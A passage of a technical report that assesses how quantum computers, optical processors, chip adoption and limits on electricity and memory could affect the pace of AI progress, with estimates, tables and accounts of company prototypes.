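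*Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (Incudini and Mazzola, 2026) claims a much larger speedup on a problem with little data. The problem involves a set of tiny magnets that each point up or down and all affect one another. The task is to draw random arrangements of the magnets with the probabilities they would have at a low temperature. Some types of neural network need samples of this kind, but today's language models don't.

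Ordinary programs change an arrangement a little at a time and accept or reject each change. Earlier quantum versions copied those changes and gained a quadratic speed-up. Incudini and Mazzola instead let a simulated quantum system propose the changes, so the process reaches the right probabilities in roughly the cube root of the usual number of steps. With the quadratic gain, the speed-up is sixth-degree, so 10¹² ordinary steps become about 100 quantum ones. They estimate that the break-even time falls from about 1,000 years to less than a day.

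This seriously challenges the idea that quantum search and sampling are limited to quadratic gains. However, the measurements of how the number of steps grows cover sets of only 3 to 10 magnets, and the break-even estimate extends that trend to much larger ones. The timing for graphics chips also left out some standard ways of running many copies of the calculation together. If the trend holds, the next question will be whether a useful AI model can be built around this kind of sampling.

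### Learning from quantum data

Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data come from a quantum system. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) finds that, for systems with more than a few tens of sites, such as atoms in a row, an error-corrected quantum computer is faster than an ordinary computer at simulating how the system changes over time. The system's description is short and therefore easy to load, while the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of sites.

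Quantum computers might also learn directly from quantum sensors. Spiropulu and Neven describe a 2022 experiment in which a quantum computer kept quantum states intact and processed them together instead of measuring each one separately. It could learn some of their properties from exponentially fewer examples than any method that measured them first. The computer did not have full error correction. Using this method in a laboratory would require sensors that can pass quantum states to the computer, and these are still under development.

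Simulation data could improve AI models for chemistry, but quantum computers would produce it slowly. *The Fast for the Curious* (2025) collects estimates of the machines needed for several tasks.

| Task | Most expensive operations | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate a system of quantum magnets | 100,000 | 87,000 | 2 seconds |
| Calculate the lowest energy of a molecule | 1 billion | 2.2 million | 8 hours |
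| Factor a 2,048-bit number | 3 billion | 29 million | 1.1 days |

The estimates rest on different assumptions, and better methods will probably lower them. If each calculation took 8 hours, one machine would calculate about 1,100 molecular energies a year. That might be enough to correct a model trained mainly on faster, less accurate calculations, but a model trained only on these results would have very little data. Ordinary methods work well for many molecules, so the quantum results would be most useful where those methods fail. They would do little to relieve the shortage of text or expert-written problems for language models.

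### How far away the machines are

Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 physical qubits, about 20,000 times fewer than the estimated number needed for the molecule. Google used it to show that a logical qubit can become more reliable as engineers add physical qubits to it, which is essential for building larger machines. Spiropulu and Neven also report that Willow outperformed supercomputers on a calculation that helps to work out the structure of molecules from magnetic measurements. Researchers need time to test such claims. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes an earlier case in which a quantum computer simulated a grid of magnets that had been too hard for brute-force methods, and researchers later reproduced the results on ordinary computers using cleverer methods.

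*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts that quantum computers will have their first practical uses when they can perform a million to a billion operations in one calculation, and broad uses in chemistry, materials and code-breaking at a billion to a trillion. Recent demonstrations of quantum advantage used only a few thousand operations. The largest AI training runs need more than 10²⁶ ordinary operations, so even a quantum computer that could perform a trillion operations could do the same training only if a quantum method needed at least 100 trillion times fewer operations.

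Forecasts of useful quantum computers mostly concern factoring. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) reports that Google researchers have mentioned the mid-2030s as a possible date for factoring a 2,048-bit number, while Jaime Sevilla and a colleague judged in 2020 that this was unlikely before 2039. Useful quantum search will probably take much longer. Shor's factoring algorithm can solve problems that ordinary computers can't as soon as a machine is large enough to run it, but Grover's search algorithm also needs fast operations. The date for factoring is therefore a poor guide to when quantum computers might help AI.

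*Quantum Advantage in Resource Estimation* (Simon, 2025) notes that the next generation of quantum computers still lacks useful applications. It proposes using them to measure the errors in quantum simulations, which could shorten some larger simulations about a thousandfold. That would bring useful chemistry closer but would not speed up neural network training.

### Extra computing power without new ideas

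In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) made an early attempt to work out what quantum computing would mean for AI. They suggest treating a quantum computer as a black box that makes some calculations faster. They think quantum algorithms usually speed up precisely defined problems and rarely produce new ways of thinking about them. Quantum computers could therefore create a surplus of computing power, like the hardware overhang discussed earlier, without supplying the ideas needed to use it.

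Sevilla and Moreno worry that developers might use this extra power for brute-force search instead of designing AI systems they understand. Quantum AI would also be harder to inspect while it runs, because measuring its state disturbs the calculation. Both problems arise only if quantum computers become useful for AI, which Sevilla and Moreno leave as an open question in what they describe as an exploratory analysis. Tang's algorithm is a small exception to their claim about ideas, since research on a quantum method led to a better method for ordinary computers.

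### Better materials for ordinary chips

Sevilla and Moreno also ask whether quantum computers could speed up AI indirectly by improving ordinary computers. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising uses for quantum computers. Quantum simulations might help engineers find materials that conduct electricity with less waste, store data in less space or remove heat more easily. AI developers could then benefit without changing their software or loading training data into a quantum computer.

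If one new material doubled the price-performance of AI chips, the larger training runs it allowed would add about 3 to 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or two to four months of progress at the present pace. To make AI improve faster year after year, quantum computers would have to help find better materials repeatedly, and chipmakers would have to put those materials into products faster than they do now.

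Simulation is only one part of that work. Researchers still have to make a promising material, check that it behaves as predicted and find a way to manufacture it reliably. If simulation takes up a tenth of the development time, even instant simulation would shorten the wait for a new chip by only 10%. Quantum computers could make a bigger difference if they helped researchers find materials they would otherwise have missed, or rule out bad candidates before spending years testing them.

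## What optical computers could do for machine learning

Optical computers suit neural networks much better than quantum computers do, because light can perform the networks' main calculation directly. In each layer, a network multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a table of weights (a matrix), then applies a simple function to each result. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications but only 1,000 uses of the simple function. A machine that used light only for the multiplications would therefore still do nearly all the arithmetic with light. Some quantum computers also use light, but the optical computers discussed here do ordinary, non-quantum calculations.

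### How light multiplies a vector by a matrix

Suppose a network has to calculate 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5. An optical computer can do this with a display, a partly transparent screen, a lens and a light detector. Two pixels on the display shine at 50% and 20% of full brightness. Light from the first passes through a spot on the screen that lets 80% through, and light from the second passes through a spot that lets 50% through. This leaves 40% and 10% of full brightness. The lens brings both beams together on the detector, which measures their sum, 50%.

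The screen is a spatial light modulator, and a computer can set the transparency of each pixel. To multiply by a whole matrix, the optics send a copy of the display's image through each row of weights and onto that row's detector, so all the multiplications happen in one pass of the light.

Other machines guide light through narrow channels on a silicon chip. Many of them use Mach–Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam in two, delay one half slightly and bring the halves back together. The delay determines how much light leaves through each of two exits. If φ is the delay as an angle, with 360° for a full wavelength, the share leaving through the first exit is

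cos²(φ/2)

A delay of a third of a wavelength, or 120°, makes the interferometer multiply the beam's brightness by 0.25. In a mesh of interferometers, beams split and recombine many times, and a computer can choose the delays so that the whole mesh multiplies a vector by a given matrix. *Photonic matrix multiplication lights up photonic accelerator and beyond* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2022) also reviews a third approach, which gives each number its own wavelength so that many numbers can share one channel.

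### Why light might use less energy

In *The physics of optical computing*, McMahon (2023) expects any advantage of optical computers to come mainly from three properties of light: it offers about 100,000 times the bandwidth of electronics, many beams can work side by side in three dimensions, and it loses almost no energy as it passes through a lens. In an extreme case, light scattering through white paint multiplies a vector by a random matrix with more than a million rows and columns, though nobody can choose the weights. McMahon rejects the common explanation that optical computers would be fast because light is fast. Electrical signals cross a chip at about a fifth of the speed of light in a vacuum, and light in a silicon channel reaches only about two fifths.

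Electronic chips are still hard to beat. Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit multiplications per second, about 4 million at a time. A flat optical chip holds about a million components per square centimetre, compared with 10 billion transistors on an electronic one. McMahon therefore thinks the best near-term design sends light through open space and uses a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix. Processing one vector per nanosecond, it would do 10¹⁷ multiplications per second, 25 times as many as the H100. His group's prototype did more than 500,000 multiplications in each pass of light, but its data input and output were so slow that it performed many orders of magnitude worse overall than an electronic chip.

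Large matrices also need very little light per multiplication. A detector counts photons, the smallest units of light, and the count varies by chance. If the average is 10,000 photons, the typical error is the square root of that, 100 photons or 1%. The error depends on the total number of photons, however many products they represent, so for the same 1% error a sum of 100 products needs 100 photons per product and a sum of 10,000 needs one. *Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023) found in simulations that transformers can use this effect, so doubling the width of a matrix roughly halves the light energy per multiplication. In an electronic chip, the energy per multiplication stays about the same whatever the matrix size.

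### The cost of converting data

Data in a computer are digital and electronic, so an optical processor first has to read each number from memory, turn it into a voltage and use that voltage to control a beam of light. After the multiplication, it has to measure the light, turn the measurement back into a digital number and store it. These conversions can use far more energy than the light itself.

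Suppose that converting one number in either direction, or setting one weight, takes energy E. A machine with an N by N matrix processes B input vectors with the same weights. It converts B × N input numbers and B × N output numbers, and it sets N² weights, so the total energy is E × (2BN + N²). In return, it performs B × N² multiplications. Dividing the energy by this number gives

energy per multiplication = E × (2/N + 1/B)

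The table shows the result in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) when E is 1 picojoule.

| Matrix size N | One input (B = 1) | 1,024 inputs | Weights set once and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.03 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| 1,024 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 1.0002 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 |

Anderson and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, uses about 0.3 picojoules for each multiplication and addition. An optical processor that has to load new weights for every input uses more than three times as much energy per operation, however large the matrix is.

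The weight term, 1/B, disappears if the weights stay in place for an unlimited number of inputs, but the machine then needs enough optical hardware to hold the whole model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would fill 160,000 modulators of 10 million pixels each. A smaller machine has to load the model in pieces, and liquid-crystal modulators take milliseconds to change. At one vector per nanosecond, the machine could have processed a million vectors in each millisecond it spends waiting.

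A realistic value of E is higher than 1 picojoule. The components in Anderson and colleagues' estimates use about 12 picojoules to load a number and 8 to read one out. If the weights stay in place, conversion takes about 20/N picojoules per multiplication. This equals the A100's 0.3 picojoules at a matrix size of about 70 and falls to a hundredth of that at about 7,000. McMahon, who also worked on *Optical Transformers*, was more cautious later that year, writing that optical processors would probably need matrices larger than 10,000 to have any advantage. Small matrices certainly take more energy per multiplication. *LightIN*, a 2026 paper on a programmable optical chip, reports 1.875 picojoules per multiplication and addition with 4 by 4 matrices, about six times the A100's figure.

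The 2/N term shrinks as models get wider, so optical computing could in principle bring more than a one-time gain. A model with ten times as many weights and the same number of layers has matrices about 3.2 times as wide, so the number of conversions per multiplication falls by that factor. But each new model would need larger optics. And mixture-of-experts models divide their layers into smaller matrices that each receive only some of the tokens, which makes both N and B smaller.

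Some tasks avoid the input conversion because light from a scene can enter an optical processor directly, without a camera. McMahon therefore expects the first advantage over electronics to come in uses such as microscopy. Language models don't benefit from this because their text starts out as digital data.

### What Anderson and colleagues tested

Anderson and colleagues built a multiplier from a phone display, a modulator and a scientific camera to find out whether a transformer could tolerate optical errors. The device calculated one sum of products at a time and could not run a whole transformer, so they tested it on about 10,000 sums from the model's first and last layers and averaged repeated runs to remove random noise. They then added errors like those that remained to a simulated transformer with 124 million weights, which still predicted text almost as well as before.

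The energy savings are estimates for a machine that nobody has built. It would do 10 million multiplications per cycle, run 10 billion cycles per second, and load its weights once and keep them. For inference, it would use about 140 times less energy than an A100 on a language model with 530 billion weights, and about 8,500 times less on a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion weights.

The energy efficiency of ordinary AI chips keeps rising, as does their price-performance. Anderson and colleagues cite a trend of tenfold every seven years, or about 27-fold in ten. If an optical machine with a hundredfold advantage over today's chips took ten years to build, that trend would cut its advantage to less than fourfold. They still expect a gain of several orders of magnitude after ten years, partly because better memory and converters would help optical machines too. Their forecast also relies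 on much larger models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is 2,500 times smaller than the hypothetical model they considered.

### Work that light does poorly

Light beams usually pass through each other unchanged. This helps when thousands of beams must cross inside a machine, but it makes it hard to apply the simple function between layers using light. That function has to be nonlinear, for example by turning every negative number into zero, because otherwise several layers could do no more than one. Most optical processors therefore turn the light back into electrical signals after each multiplication. *A large scale photonic matrix processor enabled by charge accumulation* explains that this keeps the optical circuit simple and lets it handle more complex networks, but requires more conversions. *Nonlinear optoelectronic engine drives monolithic integrated photonic computing* (Zhu and Zhu, 2025) describes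 a compact alternative that combines a light detector with a tiny ring-shaped modulator to apply the function and pass on the signal.

Negative numbers are another problem for machines that represent numbers as brightness, since brightness cannot fall below zero. Anderson and colleagues split the inputs and weights into positive and negative parts and combined the four products, so each multiplication took four passes.

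Precision is harder to improve. McMahon writes that analog computers, which represent numbers as physical quantities such as brightness, rarely achieve more than 10 bits, or about 1,000 distinguishable levels. Each extra bit also roughly doubles the energy a converter uses. The output converter in Anderson's estimates uses 3.2 picojoules for 7 bits. At that rate, it would use about 25 picojoules for 10 bits and about 1,600 for 16. But neural networks usually work well at inference with 8 bits or fewer.

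Attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others, gains less from optics because it multiplies two sets of changing data. The machine can reuse the KV cache much less than the weights, because the cache is specific to one conversation while the weights are the same for every user. When a model writes one token at a time, B for attention is close to 1 and the conversion energy is close to E. The models in Anderson's energy estimates processed 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at once. AI agents' requests are often far longer, so attention would use a much larger share of the energy.

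All the remaining electronic work limits the total saving. Suppose optics take over calculations that use 80% of a system's energy and do them with a hundredth of the energy. By Amdahl's law, applied here to energy instead of time, the saving is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8

Even if the optical part used no energy, the whole system would improve only fivefold. Ordinary progress, at the rate Anderson and colleagues cite, would take almost five years to produce a 4.8-fold gain. That jump would be valuable, but it would happen only once, and further gains would have to come mostly from better electronics.

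### Why most of the work concerns inference

Training needs about three times as much arithmetic as running a model on the same text. The first step runs the text through the network, the second traces the errors backwards through it, and the third calculates how each weight should change. An optical processor that did only the first step would do about a third of the arithmetic, so it could save at most about a third of the energy used for arithmetic.

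Training also changes the weights by very small amounts. On a device that can set each weight to one of 1,000 levels, a change smaller than the gap between levels has no effect. Developers can keep a more precise copy of the weights in electronic memory and add up the small changes there, but then they have to load the new weights into the optical device after each step.

Researchers have trained small networks on optical hardware. In 2024, *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* described a device that learned to sort images of 112 by 112 pixels and could update its weights 60 billion times per second. So not every optical design is slow to change its weights. But the device performs 120 billion operations per second, less than 1/30,000 of what an H100 performs.

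Inference machines could still help with reinforcement learning. An optical server could generate the model's attempts while ordinary chips calculate the weight updates. If the server did this more cheaply, developers could afford more attempts. The savings would depend on how many attempts the model makes before the server has to load new weights.

### What companies have built

Two companies published papers on optical processors in *Nature* in April 2025. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor from the American company Lightmatter. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes PACE, from Lightelligence. Microsoft researchers published *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues,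 2025) in the same journal that September. In April 2026 the British company Lumai announced Iris Nova, an optical server for language models (Lumai, 2026).

| Machine | Optical matrix | Task | Precision | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | Four of 128 × 128 | Inference: text, images and Atari games | Final accuracy similar to electronic chips | Accuracy |
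| Lightelligence's PACE | 64 × 64 | Ising problems, with no neural network | 8-bit output in its successor, PACE 2 | Delay |
| Microsoft's analog optical computer | 16 × 16 | Inference on small images and curves; optimisation | 9-bit weights | Accuracy and quality of solutions |
| Lumai's Iris Nova | Up to 2,048 × 2,048 | Inference with Llama 8B and 70B | Equivalent to 4- or 8-bit whole numbers | Speed and energy, according to the company |

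Lightmatter's result is the strongest published evidence that an optical processor can run ordinary neural networks. Heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* reports that earlier optical processors had managed only simple demonstrations. Lightmatter's machine ran the language model BERT and the image-recognition network ResNet about as accurately as electronic processors, according to Nature Asia (2025). It also wrote text in the style of Shakespeare, classified film reviews and played Pac-Man. The machine still relies heavily on electronics. AleksandarK's *Lightmatter Unveils Six‑Chip Photonic AI Processor with Incredible Performance/Watt* lists about 50 billion transistors and a million optical components.

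PACE was built for short delays and can finish a cycle in as little as 3 nanoseconds. Hua and colleagues tested it on Ising problems, which involve finding the best arrangement of interacting magnets. A solver repeatedly multiplies its current arrangement by the same matrix, so the weights stay in place. Because each step depends on the one before, a short delay speeds up the whole calculation. But language models have far more weights than PACE can hold. At its top speed of a billion cycles per second, PACE does about 4 × 10¹² multiplications per second, a thousandth of the H100's total.

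Reports of PACE's speed advantage compare it with different hardware. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports a 500-fold reduction in delay compared with graphics-chip systems. Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light* gives the same factor but compares PACE with small optical circuits and single components. Lightelligence had earlier claimed that PACE was 117 times faster than an Nvidia gaming card on an Ising problem, according to TechInsights' *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute*. These comparisons provide little evidence of how well PACE would train or run a language model.

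The matrices in both *Nature* processors of April 2025 are too small for the large energy savings that theory predicts. With the converters in Anderson's estimates, conversion alone would use about 0.16 picojoules per multiplication at a matrix size of 128 and 0.32 at 64, while the A100 uses 0.3 for the whole operation. These figures are rough, because slower converters can use less energy.

Microsoft's computer instead reduces conversion by keeping the signal analog until the calculation settles. Tiny lamps send light through a modulator, detectors turn the result into voltages, and analog circuits apply the nonlinear function and feed the voltages back to the lamps. The signal goes round this loop every 20 nanoseconds until it stops changing, and the machine then converts it to digital numbers. In the image tests, this took about nine rounds, so the machine needed only one conversion for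 about nine multiplications by the matrix. However, the method requires networks that repeat the same layer, which most current language models do not do.

Kalinin and colleagues' optical computer has 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks one after another. They trained the networks on an ordinary computer, then used the optical computer to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. Its answers matched those of a simulation of the machine for 99.8% of the images. However, an ordinary computer first reduced each image from 784 numbers to 16 using 12,544 weights, so most of the weights were not in the optical computer.

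Kalinin and colleagues project that a larger version of their optical computer would perform 500 trillion operations per second per watt, over 100 times as many as leading graphics chips. Microsoft has not built this version, which would have 25 optical modules and 100 million weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 16,000 times as many weights.

Published comparisons of optical computers with graphics chips can be out of date. *What is next for LLMs?*, a 2025 review, concludes that the most advanced optical systems are already orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than electronic ones. It lists an Nvidia graphics chip at 0.63 trillion operations per joule. Kalinin and colleagues give up to 4.5 trillion for recent graphics chips, which would reduce any advantage in the review to about a seventh.

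### Lumai's claims for Iris Nova

Lumai calls its Iris Nova server the first optical system to run language models with billions of weights in real time and claims that it uses up to 90% less energy than conventional systems (Electronics360, *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time*, 2026). Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026) describes the server as a working demonstration. Cloud companies and research institutions can test it, so independent measurements may follow.

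To cut a whole system's energy use by 90%, or tenfold, optics would have to take over work that uses at least 90% of a conventional system's energy, according to Amdahl's law. That may be possible for some workloads, but "up to 90%" suggests a best case.

A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix holds about 4.2 million weights, so Llama 70B would fill nearly 17,000 of them. A server with fewer optical matrices than that has to reload weights. Reloading adds little while the model reads a prompt of 8,000 tokens, because each set of weights then serves 8,000 inputs, and conversions use about 0.001 E per multiplication. When the model writes an answer for one user, B is 1 and conversions use about E per multiplication. Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* accordingly promotes the machine for work limited by arithmetic, and for reading prompts alongside other chips that write the answers.

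If Lumai's claims are correct, Iris Nova could make long prompts cheaper to process for AI companies and their customers. It would do little about the memory limits that slow down generating text.

### Optical links between chips

Light is much closer to wide use for moving data between chips than for doing calculations. Data centres already use optical links, which avoid the precision problems of optical processors because they carry digital data. These links help with both training and inference, and developers don't have to change their models to use them.

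Light suits this job because it loses little energy over distance. According to McMahon, the loss in electrical wires is about 10,000 times that in optical channels for signals at 10 billion cycles per second. A single fibre can also carry many wavelengths at once, together transmitting more than 10¹³ bits per second. The equipment at each end still uses energy. McMahon mentions commercial units that send 400 billion bits per second with about 10 watts, or 25 picojoules per bit. Sending an 8-bit number therefore takes 200 picojoules, as much as nearly 700 multiplications on an A100. Over very short distances wires use less energy, but engineers are bringing the optical equipment closer to the chips as it improves.

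Lightmatter now concentrates on optical links between chips. Its paper *A New Kind of Computer* describes the company's optical processor as a look at the future and connecting millions of chips as today's problem. In 2025 the company showed four racks of production hardware for its optical links, according to its *Building What Comes Next*. Lightmatter claims that its newest link carries eight times as much data as existing ones in the same space.

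In the earlier example of a training step that spends 20% of its time on communication, links eight times as fast make the step about 21% faster. If the arithmetic is already ten times as fast, the same links make the step 2.7 times as fast.

Optical links can carry more data than electrical wires, but they don't make each signal arrive much sooner. Light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of fibre, and signals in good electrical wires move at a similar speed. Optical links therefore increase throughput more than they reduce the minimum time for a training step.

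Optical links between chips could also make optical processors more competitive. Once data travel between chips as light, electronic processors have to convert them to electrical signals, so they need a conversion step too, while an optical processor could take in the light directly. McMahon considers processors in optically connected data centres promising ones to replace with optical versions.

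## How chip supply, electricity and adoption limit the effect

The earlier estimates of what better chips would add to AI progress assumed that developers already had them. But a new chip takes years to get from first design into most of the world's data centres. Shortages of memory or electricity can also keep developers from using the full speed of the chips they have bought.

### From a design to a working data centre

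Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code, turn the code into a layout, and send the finished layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. In Tom's Hardware's *This is how AI should be used*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says that getting from the first code to tape-out usually takes 18 months to two years. The factory then makes the processors, memory companies supply stacks of memory, and a packaging plant joins them. According to Epoch AI, finished chips usually go on sale weeks or months after their main parts are made.

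*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chipmakers need roughly another year to produce as many new chips as already exist. Developers also need data centers to house the new chips.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Design, from first code to tape-out | 18 to 24 months |
| From making the main parts to selling the chip | Weeks or months |
| Producing as many new chips as already exist | About 12 months |
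| Building a data centre that draws a gigawatt | About 2 years |
| Training a leading model | About 3 months |

These times overlap, because companies start building data centres before the chips for them are ready. Even so, Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips in late 2024, and a year later the American think tank IFP knew of no published model trained on them. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) also reports that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper, the previous generation. Developers may have trained models on Blackwell without saying so.

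Software can delay the benefit further. Blackwell chips calculate about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. But 4-bit numbers are less precise, and in December 2025 IFP found no evidence that leading developers were using them to train large models. Developers who buy these chips can't use the extra speed for training until they learn to train with 4-bit numbers.

### How slowly the average chip improves

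Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips when a chip twice as fast comes out. If chips last five years and the company only replaces those that wear out, it buys 20,000 new ones a year. A second company also starts with 100,000 chips but doubles its total every year and keeps the old ones.

| Years after the new chip comes out | Average speed, constant number of chips | Average speed, number doubles every year |
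|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.97 |

A new chip spreads much faster when companies are buying chips to expand than when they are only replacing old ones, at least in the first few years. Blackwell spread quickly because the AI industry has been growing quickly. The shares below come from adding up Epoch AI's estimates of the compute sold in each quarter, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic).

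| Quarter | Blackwell's share of compute sold that quarter | Blackwell's share of all compute sold since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 27% | 7% |
| January–March 2025 | 48% | 19% |
| April–June 2025 | 54% | 27% |
| July–September 2025 | 58% | 35% |

Blackwell made up nearly half of new sales within two quarters but didn't reach half of the world's total until about mid-2026. These figures also run ahead of actual use because they include chips that have been sold but not yet switched on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a delay between Nvidia's sale of a chip and OpenAI's use of it. It also notes that OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so old ones stay in use for several years.

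A leading developer can get ahead of the average by putting its newest chips into one large training run. But even new clusters often mix old and new chips. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus data centre had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 newer Blackwell chips. IFP calculates that the Hopper chips supplied over 70% of its computing power.

University researchers wait longer for new chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips named in research papers, using partly projected figures for 2026. It finds 15,327 mentions of the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and only 902 of the newer Blackwell chips.

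These delays postpone the gain from a better chip without making it smaller. If chips began to improve faster every year, the average chip in use would eventually improve at the new rate too, a year or more behind the newest ones.

### Why the scarcest input matters most

A company needs money, electricity and memory for every chip it runs, so the scarcest of them sets the limit:

number of chips = min(budget / price per chip, electricity / power per chip, memory supply / memory per chip)

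Suppose a company can afford 100,000 chips but has electricity for only 60,000 and memory for 80,000. It can run 60,000. Halving the price of a chip would save money but wouldn't let the company run more chips. Halving the power each chip draws would raise the number to 80,000, a gain of only a third, because the company would then run out of memory.

Electricity limits the gain from faster chips at sites that already use all the power they can get. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 but draws twice the power. Such a site could replace its H100s with only half as many B300s, so its total arithmetic would rise by about 26%. A company with spare electricity would get about 47% more arithmetic per dollar spent on chips. For AI agents, the gain per watt is much larger, about fourfold over the H200 on Epoch AI's inference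 index.

The AI chips that Epoch AI had counted by early 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 would need about 9 gigawatts if past trends continued. Since a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, getting more computation from each watt is often the quickest way to raise an existing site's output.

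Memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 for chips from four large designers, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by Digital Today. That alone doesn't prove a shortage, because newer chips also contain more memory. But SK Hynix, one of the three main suppliers, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its 2026 memory production. IFP says Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory and packaging capacity, so when supplies are tight, making more of one means making fewer of the other.

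When memory is scarce, the best chip depends on the workload. The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The memory in 1,000 H200s would be enough for about 1,760 H100s, which would do 76% more arithmetic. Making H100s might be the better use of that memory for training, but H200s could be worth more for long conversations with many users. Software can also reduce the memory needed, since storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the space they take up.

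Money may become the main limit again. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter (*AI data centers*). They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings. Leading AI developers could still get more compute by outbidding other users, even if the total grew slowly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

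### Whether cheaper compute reduces spending

If the price of compute halves and a developer buys three times as much, its spending rises by half. If it buys only 1.5 times as much, its spending falls by a quarter. Better chips therefore reduce spending only if developers run out of profitable uses for compute.

There is little sign of that so far. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a similar pattern over a longer period, in which compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and investment in compute about 2.5-fold.

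But spending and chips improving together doesn't show that better chips caused the spending. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in 2025 dollars, allow a rough check:

| Period | Price-performance | World spending on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | Nearly flat | From $3.8 billion to $26.9 billion a quarter |
| Mid-2024 to late 2025 | Roughly doubling each year | From $26.9 billion to $60.1 billion a quarter |

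Spending grew much faster while chips were hardly getting cheaper. The most likely reason is that ChatGPT's success convinced companies that AI would be worth a great deal. Cheaper compute may have supported spending in the second period, but it was clearly not the main cause of the boom.

Developers are unlikely to treat better chips mainly as a way to save money. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for the text and code that AI models produce was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A developer that is turning customers away can sell the extra output from a better chip. That income may pay for more chips, though a chip seller with a long queue of buyers can keep much of the gain by raising its prices.

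Better chips also account for a larger share of the growth in compute as spending growth slows. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the 49% trend, better price-performance would account for a bit over two fifths of current growth on a logarithmic scale, compared with less than a quarter at the 2023 pace.

### Blackwell and the pace of AI progress

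Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up as Blackwell spread, as it might have if faster hardware mattered a great deal. Blackwell went from almost none of the world's AI compute in September 2024, just before it went on sale, to about half two years later. The record score on the index rose at about 15 points a year from September 2024 to August 2025 and kept that pace until September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

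The effect to look for is small, however. IFP estimates that for training with 8-bit numbers, the B300's price-performance is about 1.4 times the H200's. At the two slopes used earlier (4 and 6.5 points per log unit), that advantage would add 1.4 to 2.3 points by allowing larger training runs. This is one or two months of progress, too little to distinguish from the usual variation between models. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, the advantage would rise to about 4.3 times and the gain would be 6 to 10 points, which might be detectable.

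Blackwell's effect could also have been delayed, because faster research takes several years to produce its full gain and developers may have used few Blackwell chips for training before 2026.

Better chips were already part of the trend in AI progress. Without Blackwell, progress might have slowed unless developers had spent far more on Hopper chips. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the steady rate of progress is consistent both with Blackwell being important and with better methods having produced most of the gains. The steady rate is evidence against the idea that each new generation of chips makes AI progress visibly faster.

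The next generation of chips will be equally hard to judge. Nvidia has started shipping its Rubin chips, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Based on how Blackwell spread, Rubin chips won't make up half of the world's AI compute until at least 2028.

### Chinese developers under export controls

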